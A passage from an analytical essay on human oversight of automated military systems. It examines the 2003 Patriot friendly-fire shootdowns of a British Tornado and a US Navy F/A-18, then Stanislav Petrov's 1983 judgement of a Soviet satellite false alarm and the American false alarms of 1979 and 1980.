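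According to the Ministry of Defence, when ZG710 began to descend, its flight profile met the computer's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The RAF board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Times reported in *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war.

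Iraq's air force never flew during the war either. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that any aircraft over Iraq was therefore American or British "almost by definition" (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*). A Patriot crew could not know on the third day of air strikes that Iraqi pilots would stay on the ground, though this was easier to see by April. But the people who set the criteria had had months to consider which missiles Iraq could fire.

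The battery had none of the information that might have contradicted the label. The Tornado's Mode 4 transponder did not respond. Ground crew had tested it before engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported no fault, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any interrogation during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The RAF had a procedure for returning without IFF, but Main and Williams had no reason to use it.

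The battery could also have tried Mode 1, but it had not loaded the codes, which the board counted as a contributory factor. Loading them might have made no difference for this aircraft, because a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too.

Of the evidence the crew lacked, the wider air picture would probably have been the most useful, because it did not depend on the Tornado's transponder. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to headquarters. The board thought that a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

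Early reports put some of the blame on the dead airmen. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a claim that the Tornado had missed the zone cleared for returning aircraft, but the board found that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights. The fault lay with the planning, which had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions and fields of fire.

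### One minute, and who fired

The crew had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado on its own as its flight path changed. On Vincennes, by contrast, another minute would have helped Captain Rogers only if somebody had used it to check the altitude.

The crew could not have known this. The board could call reclassification probable because it had the aircraft's data recorder and knew where the Tornado was going. Waiting also went against the crew's training. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their instruction covered generic threats and gave little attention to recognising false alarms. If the missile had been real, it would have been homing in on their radar, and waiting could have killed them.

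Sources differ on how far the launch was the crew's own act. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile and had a minute to decide whether to fire. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense", followed the rules of engagement and were not negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Both descriptions fit approval mode. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, also separates the system's classification from the crew's launch, but takes the sequence of events from the British inquiry.

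Hawley, the Army psychologist, attributes more of the responsibility to the automatic mode. He traces both shootdowns to the Army's decision to switch Patriot to automatic and assume that nothing else had to change. He also writes that a precaution adopted after the Tornado shootdown allowed batteries to "remain" in automatic, which implies that they were already using it. The Defense Science Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic". These statements describe Patriot units in general, whereas the RAF board had witness statements from this incident. The evidence better supports a decision by the crew, although none of these accounts gives the position of the switch.

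The answer doesn't matter much, because in override mode the crew would have needed a reason to intervene, and they had none. They would have had the same minute to stop the engagement, the same symbol in front of them and the same lack of a transponder reply.

### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at it, which damaged the radar and hurt nobody, according to Central Command's first statement, carried by Fox News. The Defense Science Board says the battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site. Two days earlier, a Patriot crew had shot down the Tornado because they feared an anti-radiation missile.

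Government Executive reported that the Patriot crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and that it misidentified the F-16 as hostile. If this is right, the operators had a formal veto over any launch but were not at the console to use it. The article gives no source for this detail, and the official summaries cover this incident in much less detail than the two fatal ones. An Army lessons-learned briefing quoted in the same article recommended running Patriot manually and avoiding letting batteries operate on their own.

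### Missiles that were not there

Before the invasion, Patriot radars had also begun showing crews ballistic missiles that did not exist. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, described one such moment in *Blue On Blue* (2004). Soldiers in the battalion's operations centre were watching the symbol of an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18.

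*"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a post on Military.com, quotes Riggs as saying that false tracks appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion. Soldiers trying to check them with other batteries had only unreliable mobile phones. This account comes from one reporter, but Army documents support the main point. An internal report quoted by Riggs says that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the war, but nobody had told the units in Kuwait. The U.S. Army's information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) confirms that Patriot sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not share information about anomalies. It adds that crews had little general knowledge of the settings loaded into Patriot at start-up or how they affected the air battle.

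Crews could not easily train for false tracks. Riggs watched Raytheon's trainer explain that he could not make the system reproduce them for practice, and course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list false targets among the things the simulators did not train for. So the crews knew that some missiles on their displays were not real, but had no reliable way to tell which.

### An order to get ready

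After the Tornado shootdown, commanders looked for a way to stop Patriot from firing before anyone had examined the target. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Hawley thinks they wanted a "second look". He later wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that putting the launchers on standby had been a poor way to prevent automatic engagements.

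The arrangement worked as follows:

1. In automatic mode, Patriot would engage any track it classified as a threatening ballistic missile unless someone stopped it.
2. With every launcher on standby, it had nothing to fire, so the engagement could not go ahead.
3. When a launcher returned to ready, nothing held the engagement back any longer, and the first available launcher fired.

Standby thus gave commanders something close to approval mode, because no missile could launch without a human act. But the order that released the missile was "ready," which would sound like a step before the decision to fire to anyone who had forgotten the batteries' setting.

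Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18C Hornet back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission over Iraq, alongside a second Hornet. Patriot batteries near Karbala were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division. In Hawley's account, the system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director, who coordinated the batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so his order caused them to fire.

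Central Command released a summary of its own investigation in December 2004. The Washington Post, in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the summary, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", after which two missiles "were launched". The summary adds that the procedures for obtaining launch status "were violated", but doesn't say how.

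The quoted wording is compatible with Hawley's version, but the newspaper's paraphrase removes the ambiguity on which the case depends. Riggs's unnamed Army sources also described an order to bring the launchers up, which they said had in effect "cocked the gun" for an automatic launch. Hawley's explanation deserves considerable weight because he worked on the Army's later study of the shootdowns and had access to people who had investigated them. Central Command's summary does not establish what the officer intended.

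The battalion could still have aborted the missiles in flight, and an Army board later said it should have, but someone would have had to realise the mistake almost immediately. Navy officials told White's father that White had reported two flashes in his night-vision equipment and tried to evade the missiles, which reached him in less than ten seconds.

### A mistaken jet or a false missile

Central Command and Hawley disagree about what Patriot was tracking. In Central Command's account, a first battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which assigned the aircraft a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it and the troops it was protecting were the missile's target. The operators grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The summary contains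 no explanation of how a jet was mistaken for a much faster missile.

Hawley says there was no object behind the missile track. Electromagnetic interference had created the track, and the battery fired at it. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it and turns on its own radar seeker as it gets close. The seeker found no ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

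The Army command responsible for air and missile defence in the war gave some support to the interference explanation. In a history described in the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the command said that signals from the mass of electronic equipment on the battlefield had interfered with one another, and that this could have contributed to the loss of the American fighter.

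Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and co-author of the Soviet early-warning study cited earlier, worked out how it might have happened. His slides, *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, start with two similar Patriot radars operating in the same mode. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If a pulse from the second radar bounces off an aircraft and reaches the first, the first may register it as a late echo of its own pulse and show a second object farther away.

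Postol writes the extra path as dL = c dt + dR, where c is the speed of light, dt is the delay between the two radars' pulses and dR is the difference in the distances they travel. The radar calculates distance as if every pulse had gone out and come back, so it places the false object dL/2 beyond the aircraft. A delay of a tenth of a millisecond corresponds to 30 kilometres of travel, which moves the object back by about 15 kilometres if dR is small. Because the false object is farther away in the same direction, it also appears higher than the aircraft. Postol found that, for certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, the false object's apparent height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

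Postol called this a guess, and it remains one, but it would partly reconcile the two accounts. The missile would be false, as Hawley says, but a real aircraft would have produced it, which is close to what Central Command says. It might also explain why White was in the interceptor's path, which Hawley attributes to bad luck. A false target of this kind lies beyond a real aircraft as seen from the radar, so an interceptor fired toward it could pass near that aircraft.

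According to Riggs's sources, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the records that might have settled the matter may not exist. Their account calls for some caution, because Riggs writes in one passage that the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile and in another that it appeared as a ballistic missile. It appeared as an anti-radiation missile, according to both the British inquiry and the Army's human-factors study.

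On either account, the reports that persuaded the command centre were weaker evidence than they seemed. Two batteries and a headquarters agreed, but all three used the same kind of radar and software and passed tracks to one another, so an error common to the equipment would show up in each place. If Postol is right, the presence of several Patriot radars in the area helped cause the error, so further Patriot reports could not have corrected it. The crew of Vincennes had made a similar mistake when they counted two supposed reports of an F-14 as separate sources.

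### Three shortfalls

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance. It judged the defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight confirmed intercepts and one probable. The board's public summary says there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents, but it identifies three shortfalls.

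The first was the poor performance of Mode 4. The board was "puzzled" that a fault familiar from exercises had never received enough support to be fixed properly, and it also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. The second was the lack of a shared air picture. Military planners tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft routinely exchanged tracks and identified them consistently, but the systems lacked the necessary links and means of matching tracks. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with only a weak connection to its own battalion. The third was the operating protocol. The protocol, the displays, the software and the operators' training to trust it were poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

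The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced all three problems at once. Mode 4 failed, the crew had no shared picture, and they had learned to accept the system's label. White's case fits the list less well. The batteries and the command post were in contact, which spread the false report and made it more convincing. Better links would have helped if they had carried another kind of evidence, such as an aircraft controller's knowledge that two Hornets were on their way home.

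The trust the board described made some sense as a defense against missiles. The Arms Control Association reports that crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage one type of Iraqi missile, the FROG-7. Crews who stopped to question every track might have let real missiles through. But the Army carried the same trust over to a situation in which friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles (a later section gives the numbers).

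### The Army's human-factors assessment

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how Patriot crews had got into this position. He put the difficulty of staying alert as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory's team spent the summer and autumn reading the investigation files, interviewing specialists and watching crews train. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, summarises the findings. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for taking soldiers into account when it designs equipment.)

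The explanation starts with what the team called undisciplined automation. Patriot's designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and warnings did not reach operator training or procedures. Users still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

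Patriot's apparent success in 1991 strengthened that belief. Training concentrated on drills that crews could perform quickly and correctly, and units judged their readiness for combat by their performance in those drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion positions. The team concluded that by the time the war began, Patriot crews were prone to automation bias, which means following the machine's output instead of checking other information.

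The Army's board of inquiry reached a similar view. It criticised "rote drills" and wrote that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The RAF board called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", while The Times described them as inexperienced. Both descriptions can be true, because a crew can complete all the training the Army requires and still lack the experience to recognise a false alarm.

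Neither document shows what the operators were thinking on the two nights. Vane had told the team that he did not want another dissection of the incidents, and Hawley describes the resulting model as a broad explanation, not a reconstruction of each action. Hawley had been warning the Army about the automatic mode since 1992, so he was not a neutral observer. His conclusions are still credible, because the Army board and the Defense Science Board criticised the same habits, and the RAF board described the training in almost the same words. His conclusions explain well why a Patriot crew would be unlikely to question a label, but they are less useful for judging whether questioning it would have worked.

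### In effect fully automated?

This history is the basis for Hawley's claim that an inadequately trained crew leaves an automated system "de facto fully automated". The Tornado shootdown fits the claim fairly well. The computer classified the track, the rules allowed self-defence, and the crew fired. They seem to have contributed little more than a short delay. But lack of training explains only part of what happened here. An expert crew might have known that returning aircraft descended in that direction, or doubted that Iraq had fired such a missile, and held off for a few more seconds. They would still have had no working IFF and no wider picture to confirm their doubts.

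White's case fits less well. A fully automatic Patriot would have fired as soon as it accepted the track. This one was on standby and would have stayed there if the tactical director had said nothing. His order was necessary for the launch, although he did not intend it to cause one, so calling the system fully automated hides his part in it.

Some evidence also suggests that Patriot crews could refuse to fire. According to Riggs's sources, another battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the track of White's companion aircraft change from unknown to ballistic missile. It had orders to launch, but it was farther from the apparent threat, so its officers had more time to examine the flight data, and they did not fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's aircraft lost contact with the command post and then saw what appeared to be fifteen ballistic missiles at once. It had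 the authority to engage them, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. The sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft.

If those reports are accurate, officers from the same battalion, with much the same training, behaved quite differently when they had more time or had just seen the system fail. Hawley had written earlier, in Armed Forces Journal, that poor training combined with extensive automation "can result in" a fully automated system. That wording allows for such differences, and the evidence supports it better than his unqualified statement of 2017.

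Hawley adds that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise such systems, because humans are so poor at staying alert and stepping in at the right moment. If no amount of training is adequate, then every system of this kind is fully automated in practice, and the later version of the claim can't be used to distinguish good crews from bad ones.

### Could the operators have queried the track?

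A defender of the Army could argue that Patriot gave its operators a way to check. Riggs's sources describe a tab that showed more data on a track, including whether it was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The battery to the south apparently used such data and held its fire, so one could argue that the others had an effective veto and neglected to use it.

This argument is weak in the Tornado's case. The query that mattered most was IFF, and the computer's label already reflected the lack of a reply. The track's speed and direction had also met the criteria. The crew could have called headquarters through the relay about the track, which appeared to be heading for them, but they would have needed an answer within a minute.

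The argument is stronger for the F/A-18, because speed should clearly distinguish a jet from a ballistic missile. How much a speed check would have helped depends on what Patriot was tracking. If the computer had mislabelled White's aircraft, checking its speed could have exposed the error. If the track was a false object of the kind Postol describes, the same error might have given it a calculated speed like a missile's, in which case the check would not have exposed it. IFF might not have helped either. According to a May 2003 news report reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan Dennis White* (2004), Patriot did not look for an IFF reply from a target it had identified as a missile, since missiles carry no transponders.

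The order to the launchers also left no time for a check. According to Riggs's sources, the interceptors launched before anyone could look at the extra data. Standby was meant to allow time for that check, and an officer who thought "ready" meant preparation would have expected to have some time left after giving the order.

The two fatal cases differ mainly in whether the operators knew what their orders would do. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado knew what firing would do, but they lacked evidence that the target was friendly. A data link, a working transponder or a few more seconds might have given them that evidence, but a better understanding of Patriot's modes would not have. The tactical director near Karbala may have had a useful check available, and he had the authority to keep the launchers on standby while someone made it. He did not know that his order would approve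 firing, so he gave it expecting to make that decision later.

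## Doubt based on other evidence: Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Unlike the Patriot crews in Iraq, Stanislav Petrov could look for the missile without relying on the computer that had reported it. He also knew the software well, because correcting its faults was his everyday job. Even with these advantages, he was not certain when he reported a false alarm. He later put the chance that the attack was real at about even.

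Most of what we know about the night comes from Petrov himself. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the Soviet Union kept the incident secret until the early 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, the former commander of its missile-defence forces, disclosed it. Petrov gave interviews for years afterwards, and they differ in some details. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes documents on Soviet nuclear accidents as virtually nonexistent, which leaves historians with memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

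### The night at Serpukhov-15

The fullest account is in *The Dead Hand* (2009) by the American journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov. Petrov, then 44, was deputy chief of the department for combat algorithms at Serpukhov-15, the station that received Oko's signals. He usually worked at a desk in a nearby building, but twice a month he took a shift as commander to keep up with the system.

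Seven of the nine satellites needed for a full set were in service that night. Each normally picked up 15 or 20 objects of interest. The computer compared these with the known characteristics of a rocket flare and discarded any that did not match. The most sensitive satellite, which the crew called number 5, was sending more than 30. It was watching missile fields that would pass from daylight into twilight during the shift, and the operators knew that dusk could confuse the satellites and the computer.

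At 12:15 a.m. a panel lit up with the word LAUNCH in red letters and a siren sounded. The computer rated the alarm's reliability as high. Petrov ordered his staff to check the satellite and the computer, but a full check would take ten minutes. The satellites also carried an optical telescope as a backup. Its images were so dim that the operators had to sit in a darkened room for two hours before watching them. The operators saw no missile. Before his staff finished checking, Petrov telephoned the duty officer at the headquarters he reported to and said that the alarm was false. The officer answered "Got it" and did not ask why.

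Petrov still had the phone in his hand when the computer reported another launch, and then a third, a fourth and a fifth. The panel changed to MISSILE ATTACK. Petrov told the duty officer again that it was a false alarm. He made this decision less than five minutes after the alert began, according to an account quoted in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013).

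Petrov then had to wait. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that 23 minutes passed before he realised that nothing had happened.

### Sunlight on high cloud

Oko's sensors looked at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would appear as a hot point against black space. This angle normally kept out most reflected sunlight. Forden and colleagues think this protection failed on 26 September for a reason the designers had not foreseen.

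By their analysis, the satellite on watch was Cosmos 1382, almost 32,000 kilometres up and nearing the highest point of its orbit. Scattered high clouds probably lay above Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field. Light reflected from clouds that high passes through much less air, so the atmosphere absorbs less of it.

The date also mattered, because near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected sunlight toward the sensors like mirrors. The sensors then received many times more light than when clouds scattered it in every direction, as they usually do. Forden and colleagues calculate that a line from Cosmos 1382 to Malmstrom, continued into space, would have met the sun when the siren went off. As different clouds began to reflect sunlight this way, the computer reported one launch after another.

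They call this a guess, but the results of the Soviet inquiry support it. Petrov told Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, that a six-month investigation had traced the alarm to the sun's reflection in clouds. According to Podvig, the official commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. Together, these findings indicate that the software mistook reflected sunlight for a rocket. The Soviet Union later added a satellite with a different viewing angle.

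The explanation also fits Podvig's account that the crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, as one would expect if nothing had broken. The four later launch reports added little to the first, because all five came from one satellite observing the same sunlit clouds.

### How good were Petrov's reasons?

When Petrov explained his doubt, he most often cited the number of missiles. His training had taught him that an American attack would be massive, and he remembered thinking, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." This was a good reason because it came from knowledge of strategy and did not depend on the computer's assessment of the signal. It was even better than he may have realised. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, explains that the Soviet network was mainly meant to detect a massive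 attack and could not deal with a small one or an isolated launch, so a report of five missiles was the kind that deserved the least trust.

The argument had gaps. Oko watched only the land-based missile fields and could not see launches from submarines, so there could have been more missiles than the five on the panel. The small number also did not rule out a real launch by accident or by a rogue crew. Petrov considered this when the panel showed a single missile, but decided it was unlikely because such weapons had locks and other precautions, and because even two officers conspiring to launch one seemed impossible to him. He probably overestimated American safeguards. In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) argues that the risks of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use were far greater than officials admitted.

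Petrov also distrusted the system because it was new. The Soviet Union had put Oko into service in late 1982 before it was ready, and Hoffman writes that Petrov's team heard that the faults could be fixed later. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. This record made an error believable, but Petrov couldn't use it to tell whether this alarm was real. In many of the known failures, satellites stopped sending data, which could make the system miss a launch but would not make it report a false one. By Hoffman's account, the LAUNCH panel had never lit up like this before. The unusual flow of data from satellite number 5 at dusk was a more specific warning sign, although Hoffman does not include it among Petrov's reasons.

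The most direct evidence was that nobody could see a missile. Petrov told the BBC that another group of observers, whom the article calls satellite radar operators, had registered nothing. They may be the telescope specialists in Hoffman's account. The telescope was on the same satellite and subject to the same light, but people interpreted its pictures, so in that respect it gave Petrov independent evidence. He expected a missile to show up in the telescope eventually, so an empty picture was weak evidence at his first call and somewhat stronger evidence at his second.

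The ground radars' failure to detect missiles was almost no evidence of a false alarm, although Russia Matters and several other accounts list it as a reason for doubt. By Hoffman's figures, a Minuteman missile took about 35 minutes to reach the Soviet Union, and the radars might detect it only in the last seven to ten. At 12:20 it was probably too early for them to detect anything, as Hoffman notes, even if an attack was coming.

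In the BBC interview, Petrov also said he doubted the alarm because it had passed every check, which most people would find reassuring about a signal. A target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checking before the computer confirmed it, and he was "not quite sure it was possible, under those circumstances". He had spent years on these algorithms and had watched many real test launches from American and Soviet sites, so he could have had a sense of how untidy a true detection usually looked. The sunlight explanation fits his suspicion, since a mirror-like reflection would have been exceptionally bright. The checks also all examined data from the same source, so passing them was weaker evidence than passing as many independent checks would have been.

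This reason is hard to assess. It depended on expertise that few duty officers had. Petrov mentioned it in an interview 30 years later, but it does not appear in Hoffman's account of the decision. Petrov may have remembered it correctly, or it may have occurred to him afterwards.

He also thought war unlikely. In a 2004 interview carried by the Sun Journal, he said that relations were terrible, but that to launch such an attack "one would have to be completely crazy". In private he disdained the party leaders and did not take their talk of the American enemy seriously. His low estimate of the base rate of real attacks was reasonable, and more accurate than his government's, but it was a personal opinion that an equally competent officer might not have shared.

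Petrov was still far from certain. He gave the odds as 50-50 to both the BBC and Shuster, and told the 2004 interviewer that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure. In his account to Shuster, the deciding reason was that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. That reason concerns how bad each mistake would be, not whether the missiles existed (a later section works through such choices formally).

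### Where the accounts conflict

Sources disagree even about the date of the alarm. Forden and colleagues put it shortly after midnight on 26 September, but Hoffman has the shift begin at 7 p.m. that day, which would put the alarm on the 27th. Three other disagreements matter more because they concern what Petrov did.

Popular versions often have Petrov keep the alarm to himself, but the evidence is clearly better that he phoned his commanders. In his interviews with Hoffman, Shuster and the 2004 reporter, he described telling them that the alarm was false. He withheld confirmation of an attack. Forden and colleagues, however, write that he "took no action". The BBC article gives both versions, first that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and later that he called army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

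Sources disagree about how far the alarm travelled without Petrov. Hoffman writes that when the panel changed to MISSILE ATTACK, a signal went automatically to higher levels of the military. Podvig agrees that the alarm passed automatically to the command post of the early-warning army, and says it appears to have reached the General Staff. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on GlobalSecurity.org, contradicts that last point. It treats the incident as a fault in one subsystem, whose data went to the warning system's command post but did not lead to a false warning to the command posts the system was supposed to notify.

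Both versions could be partly right if a raw signal went up the chain but the early-warning army never issued a formal warning. If the alarm stopped at the command post just above Petrov, his call may have been one reason.

The accounts also differ on whether he broke his orders. The BBC calls his decision a breach of instructions, because the protocol required a decision based on the computer's readouts and treated the other observers as a support service. According to the 2004 interview, Petrov had written the emergency protocol himself, and it required him to tell his superiors at once that the country was under attack. Yet the same BBC article says the decision rested with him and that no rule limited how long he could think. His centre's task of validating alarms would have been pointless if the officer could only repeat what the computer reported.

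The rules most likely gave strong priority to the computer but left the duty officer responsible for the report. Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that the Soviets were fiercely proud of their computerised warning system and that going against it took "courage and guts". Petrov's superiors don't seem to have treated his judgement as disobedience, since the reprimand he later received was about his logbook.

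### Podvig's case against a near-war

Podvig doubts that Petrov's superiors would have believed the alarm if he had confirmed it, and also doubts that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles on a warning alone. The familiar claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war requires both to be true.

Serpukhov-15 was the command centre of one division. Above it were the command post of the early-warning army, the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces and the command centre of the General Staff. Podvig finds no evidence that any of these was preparing to treat the alarm as real, and thinks they would probably have recognised the error without Petrov's help. Even a believed alarm would have led into a deliberate procedure, which Podvig reconstructs from interviews and the writings of former Soviet officers:

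1. The duty officer at the General Staff validated the alarm and arranged a conference call among the political and military leaders, probably including the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
2. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command. In normal peacetime conditions Soviet forces were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order, and this command made it possible to transmit one.
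3. The General Staff waited for positive confirmation of the attack, which would normally be the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. The leaders could then order a launch or decide against it. They might not have retaliated for a single explosion that looked accidental.

Soviet planners had reasons for waiting. In the late 1960s a government commission considered launch on warning, which means launching before any enemy warhead arrives, and recommended absorbing an attack and retaliating with whatever survived. American missiles in the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. Soviet early-warning radars were all on home territory and could not give leaders enough time for a considered decision, and satellites did little to help. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, but Podvig maintains that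 even this plan depended on first detecting explosions.

Podvig's 2003 article adds that the Soviet military expected hours or days of crisis before any nuclear war, enough time to raise the alert level of its forces. A handful of missiles on an ordinary night fit neither that expectation nor Petrov's training.

The military had also dealt with similar alarms before. In January 1978, during a visit by a senior party official, the commander of a radar site simulated a Chinese missile attack without telling his superiors. The alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, operators let a test trajectory for an American missile into the live system. Podvig notes that neither alarm started the launch procedure.

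Podvig calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated", but his version still leaves some. The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. If the September alarm had led to that command, Soviet forces would have been one step closer to war during an extremely tense autumn.

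### The case that the danger was real

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a leading critic of nuclear alert policies, took the opposite view. Futility Closet's *Close Call* (2009) quotes him on the incident: "I think that this is the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war." In *Mad Fiction* he writes that the Soviets followed the United States in adopting an "accident-prone" policy of launching on warning from satellites and radars. He argues that both sides were ready to strike first in a crisis because each knew that a few warheads could kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces, so neither could count on retaliating afterwards. In an earlier commentary, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007), he compares the decision process in both countries to "going to war by checklist".

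The mood in Moscow lends this some support. The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, published a speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made detecting preparations for a nuclear strike the agency's main objective from 1981. Its documents also indicate that in 1983 senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared a Western first strike to varying degrees. In June of that year Andropov, by then the country's leader, warned the American envoy Averell Harriman that the two powers were approaching a "red line" of war through miscalculation, according to a National Security Archive (2013) posting. Three weeks before Petrov's shift, Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

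Other specialists treat launch on warning as a real Soviet option. The Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) lists it among three types of nuclear strike that emerged from the Cold War, along with a first strike and retaliation. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) points out that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever explicitly committed to waiting until after an attack to launch.

Much of this disagreement is about whether launch on warning was only possible or actually planned. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system could technically have done it but says that it would have been extremely risky, so listing it among the available options does not refute him. He says Western observers saw Moscow's expensive warning systems and large numbers of vulnerable land-based missiles as preparation for launch on warning, and Moscow never tried to explain its actual procedures to Washington. Blair's statement about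 Soviet policy in *Mad Fiction* is brief, whereas Podvig sets out the chain of command and the order of decisions. Podvig's account of the procedure is more persuasive, though it relies heavily on the recollections of a few insiders.

Blair's argument about fear is harder to dismiss. Andropov was ill and expected treachery, so he might not have followed the planned procedure. But fear would mainly have made the alarm easier to believe. Before any launch, several headquarters would still have had to accept a report of five missiles from a new satellite system, and the leaders would have had to abandon their plan to wait. A different report from Petrov would therefore have been unlikely to lead to war, although nobody can usefully estimate the risk.

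### Testimony instead of a veto

Korducki reports from the interview with Podvig that Petrov could not have stopped or approved a retaliatory launch, so he had no formal or effective veto. He gave an expert opinion about whether the alarm was real, which others might then act on.

Testimony can still be valuable if the witness would have said something different had the facts been different. Petrov probably would have reported a massive American attack as real, because hundreds of launches on the panel would have removed his main reason for doubt, and the telescope might have shown rocket flares. But he might also have called a real launch of five missiles a false alarm, because most of his reasons would have applied to it equally well.

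Missing a small attack would have been less dangerous than it sounds. Podvig's 2003 article explains that the Soviet military did not consider it necessary to detect one, because enough of its forces would survive to retaliate. Petrov's judgement was most reliable for large attacks, which early warning was meant to detect.

Petrov told the BBC he had known that nobody would be able to correct his mistake if he made one. This was probably wrong. If he had confirmed a false attack, the centres above him could still have doubted it. If he had dismissed a real one, the automatic alarm might already have reached them, and radars would later have detected the warheads. But he had to choose without knowing how the rest of the chain would respond, and his belief that everything depended on him seems to have made him more reluctant to confirm the attack.

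The first phone call also shows the limits of Petrov's testimony. The duty officer accepted his conclusion without asking for reasons, so the officer could not have known that Petrov's staff had not finished their checks or that Petrov was relying partly on instinct. A superior who heard only "false alarm" would have had to judge the report by Petrov's reputation.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

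American officers had faced more alarming warning displays a few years earlier, but needed less intuition to dismiss them. On 9 November 1979 an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watched for missiles, was reporting a Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when the warning proved false. Data simulating a large attack had got into the live warning displays, apparently because of routine testing of an overworked computer system.

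In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused two more false warnings within days of each other. The number of missiles on the displays kept changing in ways that made no sense for a real attack, and the displays at different command posts did not match.

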